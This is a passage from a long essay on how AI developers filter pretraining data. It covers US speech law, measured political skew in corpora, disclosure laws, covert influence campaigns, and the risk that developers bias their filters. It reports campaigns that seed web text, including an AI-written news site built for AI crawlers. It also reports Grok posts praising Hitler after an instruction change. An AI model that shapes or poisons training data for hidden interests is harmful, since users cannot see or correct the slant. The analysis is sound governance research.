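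Anyone who filters by topic, as TildeOpen's developers did, faces the same disagreement about whether removing every side is neutral.

Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015) made rules based on subject matter harder to defend. A town in Arizona let political signs be larger and stay up longer than the signs a small church used to direct people to its services. The Supreme Court struck the rules down because they depended on what a sign said, even though the town wasn't favouring any viewpoint. The Court also warned that rules about who is speaking can hide a preference about what they say. That warning applies to tests of conduct. A rule that downweights every site with a hidden government sponsor is neutral. A developer who downweights such sites only when the sponsor is Russia may have good evidence for starting with Russia, but has to explain why the rule doesn't cover other governments.

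These cases bind governments. The University of Virginia had to follow them because it is part of the state, but a private university could have refused to print the same magazine.

### What *Moody* gives a developer

In 2021 Texas barred large social media platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a similar law. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that choosing and arranging other people's speech is a form of expression, as when a newspaper fills its opinion page or the organisers of a parade decide who marches, even if they exclude only a few. A state can't override such choices to get what it considers a better balance of views. Texas said it aimed to prevent "viewpoint discrimination",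 and the majority answered that the phrase refers to what governments cannot do.

A developer therefore has a good argument that no US state can force it to put pages back into its corpus for the sake of balance, but the argument could fail. The majority discussed the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube, and Justice Clarence Thomas objected that this discussion was unnecessary to the outcome. Unlike a feed, a corpus is usually hidden from people outside the company, so a court might treat it as raw material rather than an expressive compilation.

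The method of filtering could matter too. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if people decide to exclude certain posts, the Constitution protects that choice even when an algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a company that asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves the tool to determine what qualifies. By this reasoning, a developer would find it easier to defend a blocklist that its staff wrote than a learned quality classifier whose criteria nobody chose. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the decision as clearly covering only curation that enforces a platform's own content guidelines. If this is right, written criteria also strengthen a developer's legal position.

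*Moody* doesn't show that a developer's choices are fair, because the Supreme Court protects an editor's treatment of public issues "whether fair or unfair". The ruling also has no force outside the United States, and other governments may require filtering. China does, and TildeOpen's developers understood EU law to require it too.

### Editor, gatekeeper or guardian?

One view is that a developer is an editor and may choose freely. The best argument for this is that somebody has to choose, and the likely alternative is a government. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspapers that attacked them. The justices had some sympathy for the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate public opinion, but they thought state control of the contents would be worse. The same reasoning applies to a corpus, because if one official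 could order a developer to include more pages in favour of the mine, the next could order the opposite.

The comparison with newspapers also shows what is wrong with this view. Readers can see what an editor printed, compare it with another paper and cancel their subscription. The woman in the mining town sees only the chatbot's answer. She can't tell that a developer removed the residents' pages, so she has no reason to look for another model.

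Someone who sees the developer as a gatekeeper would say that it owes her an explanation. Many people rely on a small number of models, increasingly for political information. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have consulted an AI chatbot when deciding how to vote. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes a related argument in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that large technology companies "gatekeep information" about how their AI systems work, and that transparency laws help users make decisions as consumers and citizens.

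Somebody has to enforce a duty to give reasons, and an official who can reject a developer's reasons as inadequate can keep rejecting them until the developer changes its filter. Requiring only facts, such as which sites the developer excluded and under which rule, would make this harder.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman takes a third position in his 1991 essay *Epistemic Paternalism*, which defends withholding some material from people so that they reach more accurate beliefs. Judges do this when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury that would probably give them too much weight. A developer could argue that this protection matters more for a model in pretraining than for a jury, since nobody can tell the model to disregard a page or to count ten copies of a report as one.

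A judge who excludes evidence normally has no stake in the case, and lawyers for both sides know what was excluded and can appeal. A developer who filters in secret offers none of these safeguards, and might also be wrong about which pages mislead. The comparison with a judge works better when the developer filters pages for their source's conduct than for their content. Judges often exclude hearsay, a statement that someone made outside court, because nobody can question the person who made it. They don't have to decide whether the statement is true, just as a developer can downweight a page from an invented residents' group without checking the page's claims.

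These positions are more compatible than they look. A developer can be free of government control over its choices and still owe the public an explanation of them. Goldman's argument also helps only a developer whose methods people have some reason to trust.

### What speakers and users can claim

No one seems to be entitled to have AI models learn from their writing. If a developer leaves a site out of a corpus, the site stays online, people can still read it, and its owner can still criticise the developer. Similarly, authors cannot demand that a library buy their books or that a teacher assign them.

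Speakers are entitled to have false public labels corrected, even if they have no right to a place in the corpus. If a developer publicly labels a charity's website as part of an influence campaign and is wrong, the label damages the charity's reputation, and other developers may copy it.

Users have the stronger interest. They want answers that nobody has secretly steered, including the firm behind the false residents' group and the developer. That is a reason to filter out hidden campaigns and to tell users about the filter. It doesn't require giving every view equal room. A user who asks about Covid-19 presumably doesn't want the bleach cure represented in proportion to the number of websites promoting it, and the developer isn't secretly steering her if it says openly that it removes dangerous medical advice.

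### An unfiltered corpus favours whoever publishes most

A developer who doesn't filter for manipulation at all still faces these questions. The web contains more of whatever people have had the money, time and freedom to publish, rather than views in proportion to how many people hold them or how good the evidence is. Li and colleagues found that state media accounts for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, a share that results from who is able to write in Uyghur.

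Ceron and colleagues measured a different imbalance. They sampled documents, excluding code and mathematics, from the training corpora of three families of open models. They used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and used one model's label when the two disagreed. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus they sampled.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
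|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (late pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 example responses (post-training) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 preference data (post-training) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The direction of the imbalance is probably right, because a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets gave the same result for the three pretraining corpora it covered. The exact ratios are less certain, because the researchers tested their labelling method on news articles, most of which had a political leaning, whereas roughly 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. If the method wrongly labelled 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of its left-leaning total.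 But the method missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in the news test, which would make the true imbalance larger than the measured one.

The team also compared the corpora's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, with the models' answers. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ceron and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the documents caused the answers. Another reason for caution is that the pretraining corpora resembled one another even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. The experiment by Waight and colleagues is much better evidence of cause because they trained models on different documents.

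The researchers deliberately chose models whose training data barely overlapped, but the political content of the corpora was still much the same. This weakens the idea that competition between developers gives users a real choice of editors, at least among these models. It also suggests that ordinary filtering for quality and duplicates doesn't much change the political direction of web text.

Post-training data contains less political material than pre-training data, but that material is more lopsided. A developer can't blame the web for the imbalance, because it selects or generates these examples itself.

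Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what is in the data, so that people can trace a model's behaviour to it. They don't propose evening out the two sides, which seems wise, because any target for "balance" brings back the dispute that the developer hoped to avoid. Suppose the mining company has published 900 pages that are copies of 60 texts, its opponents have published 100 pages containing 90 different texts, 45% of residents support the mine, and four in five hydrologists think the wells are safe. A developer would get a different target from each of these measures.

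| What the developer treats as the right balance | Company's share | Opponents' share |
|---|---|---|
| Pages as they appear on the web | 90% | 10% |
| One copy of each text | 40% | 60% |
| Equal room for each side | 50% | 50% |
| Opinion in the town | 45% | 55% |
| Opinion among hydrologists | 80% | 20% |

None of these is neutral in a way that both sides would have to accept. But the developer can remove copies, or pages published under a false name, without picking a target share. It needs a reason that would apply to either side's pages, and it then accepts whatever shares result.

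Adding skew to a corpus can still do harm, even though every corpus is already skewed. Users have more reason to resent a developer that deletes one side's pages because it dislikes them than one that merely collected an uneven web.

### Must the effects be neutral too?

When US courts decide whether a rule is about content, they mostly look at the rule itself rather than at whom it affects. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that kept people away from the entrances of abortion clinics. Nearly everyone it affected opposed abortion, but the Court held that this alone didn't make it a rule about content. The Court still struck the law down because it restricted more speech than necessary.

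This is a sensible starting point for a developer as well. As with false claims, a fair test removes more pages from whichever side breaks the rule more often. Evening out the removals would reward that side and give every campaign a reason to accuse its opponents of manipulation.

If a filter removes much more of one side's text than the other's, that is still a warning sign, and the developer should check a sample of the filter's decisions with reviewers from both sides. The developer can also swap the names in a few test pages, so that the company's text appears to come from its opponents and vice versa, and see whether the filter's decisions change. If they do, the filter is treating the two sides differently even though the rule is written neutrally.

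Users also have an interest in the effects of removing pages, and a neutral rule doesn't protect that interest. A developer that applies a test of conduct correctly could remove the only pages that report a true fact about the wells. It would have treated the speakers fairly, but the woman in the town would know less. When only a few pages making a claim remain, the developer should therefore check whether the claim appears anywhere else before removing them, whichever side the claim helps.

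### Anonymous leaflets and paid messages

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. The Supreme Court overturned the fine in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), saying that anonymity protects unpopular speakers from retaliation.

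US law also requires many paid political speakers to identify themselves. In Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission (2010), the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend freely on election messages, but eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring sponsors to disclose their identities. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor.

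These laws are more compatible than they first appear. A lone resident has more to fear from being named than a funded campaign does, and usually has no funder to hide. The name of a campaign's sponsor is also more useful to voters than the resident's name. This difference gives a developer another reason to leave anonymous pages alone and act only on hidden payment, hidden coordination or a false claim about who is speaking.

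McIntyre's leaflets would still be a hard case. Her signature suggested a group, although she worked mostly alone, and a careless test for invented residents' groups might have flagged her. She differs from the public relations firm because she really was a concerned parent who paid taxes, whereas nobody at the firm lived in the mining town. To learn that, the developer would have to find out who wrote the leaflets, which anonymity is meant to prevent.

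A developer should have positive evidence of a paid operation before it acts, rather than making anonymous writers prove their innocence. It should also accept appeals without asking for names, as long as the people appealing can show that they control the website, for example by placing a code on it.

### Notice, appeal and the risk of helping evaders

Some fairly familiar procedures would make a filter easier to trust. In 2018 a group of academics and civil society organisations published the Santa Clara Principles, which ask social media companies to report numbers on what they remove, notify the people affected and hear appeals. For a training corpus, a developer could add a fourth step, regularly reviewing its filter list and deleting old entries unless someone renews them.

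Judges have disagreed about whether a state can require platforms to tell users why their posts were removed, as Florida and Texas both tried to do. One appeals court thought that explaining "millions of [decisions] per day" would burden the platforms too heavily. Another thought that the platforms only had to expand a complaints process they already ran. The Supreme Court left the question to the lower courts, which must decide, for each service, whether the required explanations unduly burden expression.

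A developer who excludes 500 sites for manipulation could easily publish a searchable list of them, with the rule each one broke and a summary of the evidence. Giving notice of every excluded document would be unreasonable for a corpus like Dolma 3, which started with 252.6 billion documents. Most were duplicates, in other languages or otherwise unsuitable, and nobody needs to be told that a duplicate was excluded.

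The timing of appeals matters more for training data than for social media. Facebook can restore a post in minutes, but a site owner who wins an appeal after a training run has to wait for the next model. The developer could publish its proposed exclusions two months before the run and decide appeals in that time. It could immediately restore a wrongly excluded site to the pages a model searches when answering questions.

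Publication can teach campaigns how to evade the filter, which is the usual objection to it, but this risk is much greater for detection methods than for the rules themselves. If a developer announces that it looks for shared analytics account numbers, operators will use separate accounts. The easiest way to comply with a published rule against hiding sponsors, however, is to name the sponsor, which is what the developer wanted. Similarly, the tax code is public, but tax authorities don't disclose how they choose whom to audit.

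Keeping the rules secret also protects less than developers might hope. Parscale's team built a simulated AI platform to learn what such systems favour, and any well-funded campaign can run similar experiments. Honest site owners who can't afford these experiments would gain most from published rules.

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. In the earlier example, a test wrongly flagged 19,800 legitimate pages out of a million and missed 2,000 manipulative ones. Suppose publication helps campaigns evade the test, so that it now misses 4,000, but appeals reduce the wrongly flagged pages to 4,950. The total number of mistakes falls from 21,800 to 8,950, and the share of correct flags rises from 29% to 55%. The number of successful appeals is the weakest assumption, because many owners of small sites would never hear about the list and some dissidents would be afraid to contact the developer.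 The developer would therefore also have to review a random sample of its own decisions.

If a site on the list belongs to a real manipulation campaign, notifying the site also warns the people running the campaign that they need a new domain. A developer could reasonably delay notice during an active investigation, as long as someone outside the company sees the evidence in the meantime and the delay has a fixed end.

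### What the disclosure laws would reveal

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law, codified in section 3111 of the California Civil Code, lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The ninth topic, which comes closest to filtering, is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose.

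A developer that removed every page critical of the mine could probably write that it "filtered the data to improve quality" and say no more. If the real purpose was to suppress criticism, that statement would arguably be false, but an outsider couldn't find that out. The ninth topic doesn't expressly include the filtering criteria, the excluded sites or the amount of text removed.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. According to an article on the website of the law firm ECJ, California's legislature replaced a stricter duty to describe each dataset with the "high-level" requirement, recognising that a developer's selection of datasets might be a trade secret. The law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California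 force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the state would probably have to enforce the law through its general unfair competition law.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging even this much disclosure in court. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and that even a partial account of its sources could help its rivals. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the required summaries "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). If courts agree, the law will be much easier to defend. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

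An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later. Popular AI reports that one of the judges at the hearing asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That question would be harder to answer for a law that required developers to explain political filtering. A list of data sources states facts about a product, but a developer might have to describe its own opinions to explain why it considers a site manipulative.

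The EU's template goes further in one respect, asking developers to list the domains that supplied the most text to their own crawlers, in most cases the top tenth. This list could show that a large outlet is present, but not that a developer had removed a small one, since most small sites would be missing anyway. Developers can also leave the optional field about other data processing empty, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries show.

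Under either law, the public would therefore learn about a filter for influence campaigns only if the developer chose to describe it. The most useful addition would be a comparison of the corpus before and after filtering, showing how many pages and sites each rule removed, by language and subject. Outsiders can do part of this work when the corpus is open, as Ceron and colleagues did. If it is closed, the developer could let an independent auditor examine a sample of the removed pages and publish the totals, which would tell rivals very little about where the rest of the data came from.

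## What if the developer has a stake in the answer?

A developer with a stake in a dispute can bias its corpus without breaking its own rules, mainly by investigating one side's campaigns more than the other's. OpenAI, which needs data centres, has exposed a covert Chinese campaign against them and has used a lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. Some groups that favour AI companies have also hidden who pays for their messages. These cases show that developers have a motive and an opportunity to filter unfairly, but no case found so far shows a developer filtering its critics out of a corpus.

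### Four routes to capture

Developer capture occurs when a developer's selection rules are bent to serve its own interests or those of a government, funder or supplier. Suppose a developer downweights any site that hides who pays for it. The rule is neutral as written, but the developer could still apply it in a way that favors one of these parties.

| Route | How it could bend the rule |
|---|---|
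| The developer's commercial interest | Staff look for hidden sponsors among critics of data centres but not among supporters |
| Government pressure | A developer that wants government contracts investigates foreign campaigns and ignores the government's own |
| Dependence on outside list-makers | The developer copies a list from a firm that works for AI companies |
| The shared outlook of staff | Employees who believe in AI find criticism of it odd, so they check the critics more often |

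This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith and every removal is correct. Suppose each side of a dispute over data centres has ten campaigns that hide their sponsors, each with 100 pages, and the developer has time to investigate only ten of the twenty. It picks eight of the critics' campaigns and two of the supporters', and finds the sponsor every time. It then removes 800 critical pages and 200 supportive ones. Site owners who appeal will lose, and an auditor who checks the removed pages will find no mistakes, because the bias comes from the 800 supportive pages that nobody examined.

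Outside list-makers can share a developer's interests. Data Center Watch counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) reports that it shares its recruiting with 10a Labs, a company that says it gathers "intelligence" for "AI unicorns". That doesn't mean either one supplies blocklists, but a developer that asked a firm like 10a Labs which opponents were genuine would be relying on a supplier whose clients include AI companies.

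### Data Center Bandwagon

In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose operators posed as Americans and criticised data centres in a campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for short English comments and images, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The message was that data centres were driving up demand for electricity and that households were paying for it.

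For example, the operators asked for comic strips about a power grid's capacity auction, which sets what power plants earn for being available when demand peaks. They based the strips on reporting by a real regional newspaper. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the material on X, with links to real news stories.

OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also asked ChatGPT to write insults about the Chinese dissident Li Ying. A work report they uploaded discussed creating backup accounts and keeping accounts' activity separate so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the evidence of concealment is strong.

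The campaign seems to have achieved almost nothing. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the operation had tried to interfere in it. OpenAI would benefit if people thought the opposition was foreign, so its statements to the contrary are convincing.

Outsiders doubt there is much more to find. Darren Linvill, who helps run a Clemson University group that tracks foreign influence campaigns, said in an NPR story, carried by Michigan Public as *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), "We haven't found much." He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thought the people talking about data centres were real people with real opinions. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the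 timing convenient for OpenAI, which was pushing to build more data centres.

In late August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy policy. Walker's (2026) headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, suggests a much larger effect than that number can support. DiResta points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X did not say how many people saw the posts. Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience.

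A broader search found more activity but no sign that it had created the opposition. In *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), the security company Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, or about four a day across the three countries. Alethea also describes a Russian operation that used a fake TechCrunch site to predict an earthquake near a data centre in Armenia. The company sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a reason to take the threat seriously, but it too describes the American opposition as real.

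Masley (2026) argues in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that most of the evidence consists of ineffective bot farms, negative coverage in state media and some fringe US groups. He says a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds those groups, and he accepts that they have blocked data centres in one or two places.

### When residents make the same argument

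The covert accounts made an argument that millions of Americans sincerely make. Michigan Public cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of respondents opposed building data centres in their communities, but a Harvard and MIT poll found only 32% opposed and 40% in favour, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. Even the lower figure implies a very large number of genuine opponents.

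A page's claim that data centres raise electricity bills is therefore almost no evidence of who is behind it. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 pages that make this claim, and the covert network wrote 50 of them. The developer trains a classifier on the network's posts that flags 90% of the network's pages and 10% of the others. It flags 45 covert pages and 995 legitimate ones, so only about 4% of the flags are correct. If the developer instead blocked every site the fake accounts linked to, it would remove the newspapers whose reporting those accounts used.

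In most disputes, a developer would want to fix a filter that made 995 mistakes. Here the mistakes would remove criticism of the developer's own business, so its staff would have less reason to look for them.

OpenAI also found accounts connected to a second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", that posed as ChatGPT users and claimed that someone had compromised their data. OpenAI says this was entirely false. If so, these posts are easier to judge, because either a test of conduct or a test of content would justify downweighting them. For the data centre posts, only the test of conduct can distinguish the fake Americans from the real ones.

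Some people with money at stake have already confused advocacy with manipulation. Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a huge data centre planned in Utah, claimed that the political consultancy Elevate Strategies and the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah were "two cells" working there for the Chinese government. Both deny it. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in each of the previous ten years. That doesn't fit O'Leary's reported claim that it had received millions from China.

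OpenAI's findings could make such accusations sound more plausible than they are. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler expected the report to fuel claims of foreign meddling (*OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, 2026), even though OpenAI had said the campaign didn't create the debate. A developer could easily make the same mistake if its investigators passed on a label such as "Chinese narrative" and the people building the corpus applied it to everyone who made the argument.

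### The subpoenas of 2025

OpenAI has also suspected coordination among its critics at home. In 2025 it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk or other competitors might be behind the groups. The subpoenas were part of a court fight with Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs its rival xAI and opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

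One of them was Encode, which had three full-time employees. It had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and it backed SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the nine requests the company had sent, and the blogger thezvi reproduces them with hostile commentary in *OpenAI #15*. Most concern Musk, Meta or the lawsuit, but one is for all of Encode's funding sources, with amounts and dates, and another is for all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

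Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk did not fund the group, had nothing to do with SB 53 and had never spoken to its staff. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, another of the nonprofits, said his group was not involved in the Musk case and had received no money from Musk. He said he would have told OpenAI this if asked, but it wanted everything he had on its restructuring.

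Kwon replied that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that it was surprising for a safety group to side with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon described requests for "all" documents as standard wording that lawyers later narrow, and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

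A developer looking for hidden sponsors would reasonably ask who funds an advocacy group. But the groups' agreement with Musk was weak evidence that he was paying them. A safety group might oppose the restructuring because it wants a nonprofit to stay in control, even if a business rival opposes it to hurt a competitor.

Suspicion can also make innocent details look meaningful. OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and another group, CANI, partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, said the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. A shared server can likewise mislead someone investigating websites.

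The nonprofits at least knew that OpenAI suspected them, and their lawyers could object. If a developer acted on the same suspicion while building a corpus, the nonprofits might never find out.

### Hidden messages that favour AI companies

A neutral rule would also have to cover the industry's allies. In California, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to support a bill that OpenAI had backed. Neither its outreach nor its website mentioned that OpenAI was its biggest funder, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. Some supporters learned about the funding only later. The bill would have imposed new duties on AI companies, including OpenAI, but the funding was still hidden.

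Data centre companies have similar groups. Jackson and Totoni found that Indiana Connects, Pennsylvania Connects, Connected Ohio and several others had similar websites and the same Google Ads account number. An older sister group, Virginia Connects, spent about $700,000 in one year promoting data centres to residents. Its principal officer, according to its tax filing, is Josh Levi, who heads the Data Center Coalition, an industry lobby group. Levi describes the groups as one initiative that represents the industry and educates communities.

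A group called Elevate New Mexico sent out flyers promoting Project Jupiter, a planned data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The woman on the flyer was a stock model, and the group's mailing address was in Virginia. New Mexico's ethics commission has sued to make the group register as a lobbyist. APCO Worldwide, a public affairs firm, paid for at least some of the group's digital ads. It is not clear who was paying APCO, and the reporting doesn't show that it was OpenAI.

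The case most closely connected to training data is The Wire by Acutus, a news site that had published 94 articles by April 2026. Johnston reports in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that an AI detector classified 69% of them as fully AI-written and 28% as partly AI-written. A reporter called Michael Chen, who had emailed Encode to request an interview, was almost certainly software. The site allowed AI crawlers to collect its pages, and a file written for language models described it as "independent journalism". It also let any publisher reprint its articles, which could put copies on many other domains.

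Johnston traced Acutus to a public relations firm, Novus, mainly because Novus's president promoted the site's articles and the articles often suited Novus's clients. One client is a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the super PAC's main funders. The evidence that Acutus used AI is strong, the link to Novus is plausible, and the link to the super PAC is weak. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and many others suited drug companies or Republican candidates. Johnston also has a stake, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him.

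OpenAI and Leading the Future have both distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). In a statement quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, a spokesperson for the super PAC said that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. That can be true while OpenAI's president personally funds the super PAC.

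| Campaign | What it supported | What readers weren't told | Evidence of who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Opposition to data centres | The "Americans" were operators in China | Detailed, but mostly from OpenAI's own records |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | A bill that OpenAI backed | OpenAI was the main funder | Strong |
| Virginia Connects and its sister groups | Data centres | How much varies, but one lobby group was behind them | Strong, and the lobby group acknowledges them |
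| Acutus | Several industries, including AI | The reporter was software, and nobody named the operator | Plausible for the PR firm, weak for the super PAC |

A rule against hidden sponsors and invented people would apply to the Chinese accounts. It would also apply to Acutus, whoever paid for it, and to the child-safety coalition's website for as long as the site didn't mention OpenAI's funding. To apply the rule evenly, OpenAI would have to downweight a campaign it had funded.

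### Pressure from governments and owners

A government can influence a corpus without passing a law about it. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. It isn't viewpoint-neutral, because it names one side's ideas as the thing to avoid.

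In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to apply the order by writing its principles into contracts and asking suppliers for documents such as a description of the model and its rules of use. The order covers models' answers and doesn't require anyone to remove pages from a corpus. But a company that wants government contracts can't be sure how officials will judge its model's answers, so it has a reason to drop material that might annoy them. China's standard for training data is much more direct, since it lists the messages to exclude.

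An owner can apply pressure more easily than a government can. In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it gave an answer about political violence that he disliked. A few days later he said xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then train a new model on the result.

It is unclear how far xAI carried out this plan. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts, which xAI traced to an update to the bot's instructions. Users then found that the next version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on disputed subjects. Both problems arose from instructions or retrieval, so they don't show what was in the corpus. In October xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok that borrowed heavily from Wikipedia. Outsiders can't tell whether any Grok model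 learned from a rewritten corpus, and xAI is fighting California's disclosure law in court.

Rewriting pages would be harder to detect than removing them. An auditor can count how many pages each side lost, but those counts stay the same if a developer keeps every page and changes what some of them claim. The auditor would have to compare the text with the originals.

No developer has been proven to have filtered its critics out of its training data, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the leading developers publish too little about that data for anyone to check. Developers may also have had little reason to do it, since critics' arguments appear in newspapers, court records and public meetings, and a filter that removed them all would probably damage the model and be hard to hide from staff.

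### Recusal, outside reviewers and logs

In many professions, people with a stake in a decision step aside. This is harder at an AI company, because many employees own shares and nearly everyone's job depends on the company's success. A developer could at least stop its lobbyists, lawyers and press officers from proposing sites to investigate. It could also publish a short list of subjects in which it has an obvious interest, such as data centres, AI regulation, copyright and its competitors, and let outsiders decide cases involving them.

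A simpler option is not to filter for manipulation on those subjects. If most hidden campaigns are as ineffective as Data Center Bandwagon, this would do little harm. But it would leave the industry's own hidden messages in the training data, so the developer could benefit from not filtering. Outside reviewers are a better choice when the developer can find good ones.

Social media companies used to have such reviewers. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns, according to DiResta, who worked there. The companies could see login records, while the researchers could follow a campaign across several platforms. The researchers' evidence didn't always support a company's account.

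In 2022, for example, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks that it had linked to China and Iran. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets about the US midterm elections, and 592,333 of them (84%) got no likes. A company reporting on its own discovery might have stressed the total number of tweets and left out how many got no likes.

This kind of review depends on companies sharing data and on politicians leaving the reviewers alone. X largely stopped cooperating after Musk bought it, and the observatory closed under political pressure from people who called its work censorship. DiResta has an interest in defending the observatory, but her account shows that reviewers need protection too, such as funding that neither the developer nor any single government can withdraw.

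A decision log can help in later disputes. It should record who suggested each investigation, what evidence the team found and what it decided. DiResta can say that a US government office sent her election project 15 tips in 2020, that 13 mentioned foreign state media, and that her team passed nine to platforms. Critics may still object to the arrangement, but they can argue about actual cases. For a developer, the most important entries would be the leads it chose not to follow. In the example with twenty hidden campaigns, the log would show that the developer left eight campaigns uninvestigated on one side and two on the other, as long as someone had reported them all.

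### Comparing both sides' removal rates

A swap test checks whether a filter would treat a site differently if the site took the other side. The developer matches critical sites with supportive ones that behave similarly. They might be similar in size and age, disclose their funding equally well, and use AI equally often. If the filter responds only to conduct, it should remove about the same share of each group.

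Suppose the two groups have 1,000 pages each, and the filter removes 60 of the critical pages (6%) and 20 of the supportive ones (2%). If each page were an independent case, chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0087

or about 0.9 percentage points, so the gap of four points is more than four times as large.

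But pages from one site usually pass or fail together. If each group has 50 sites with 20 pages each, the filter may have removed three critical sites and one supportive site. A fair filter that removed four of the 100 sites would produce a split at least that uneven about 62% of the time, so the same percentages would be almost no evidence of bias.

If the gap holds up across many more sites, it could still have several causes.

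| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The filter treats criticism of data centres as suspicious | Rewrite each page to argue the opposite, leave the evidence about its source unchanged, and run the filter again |
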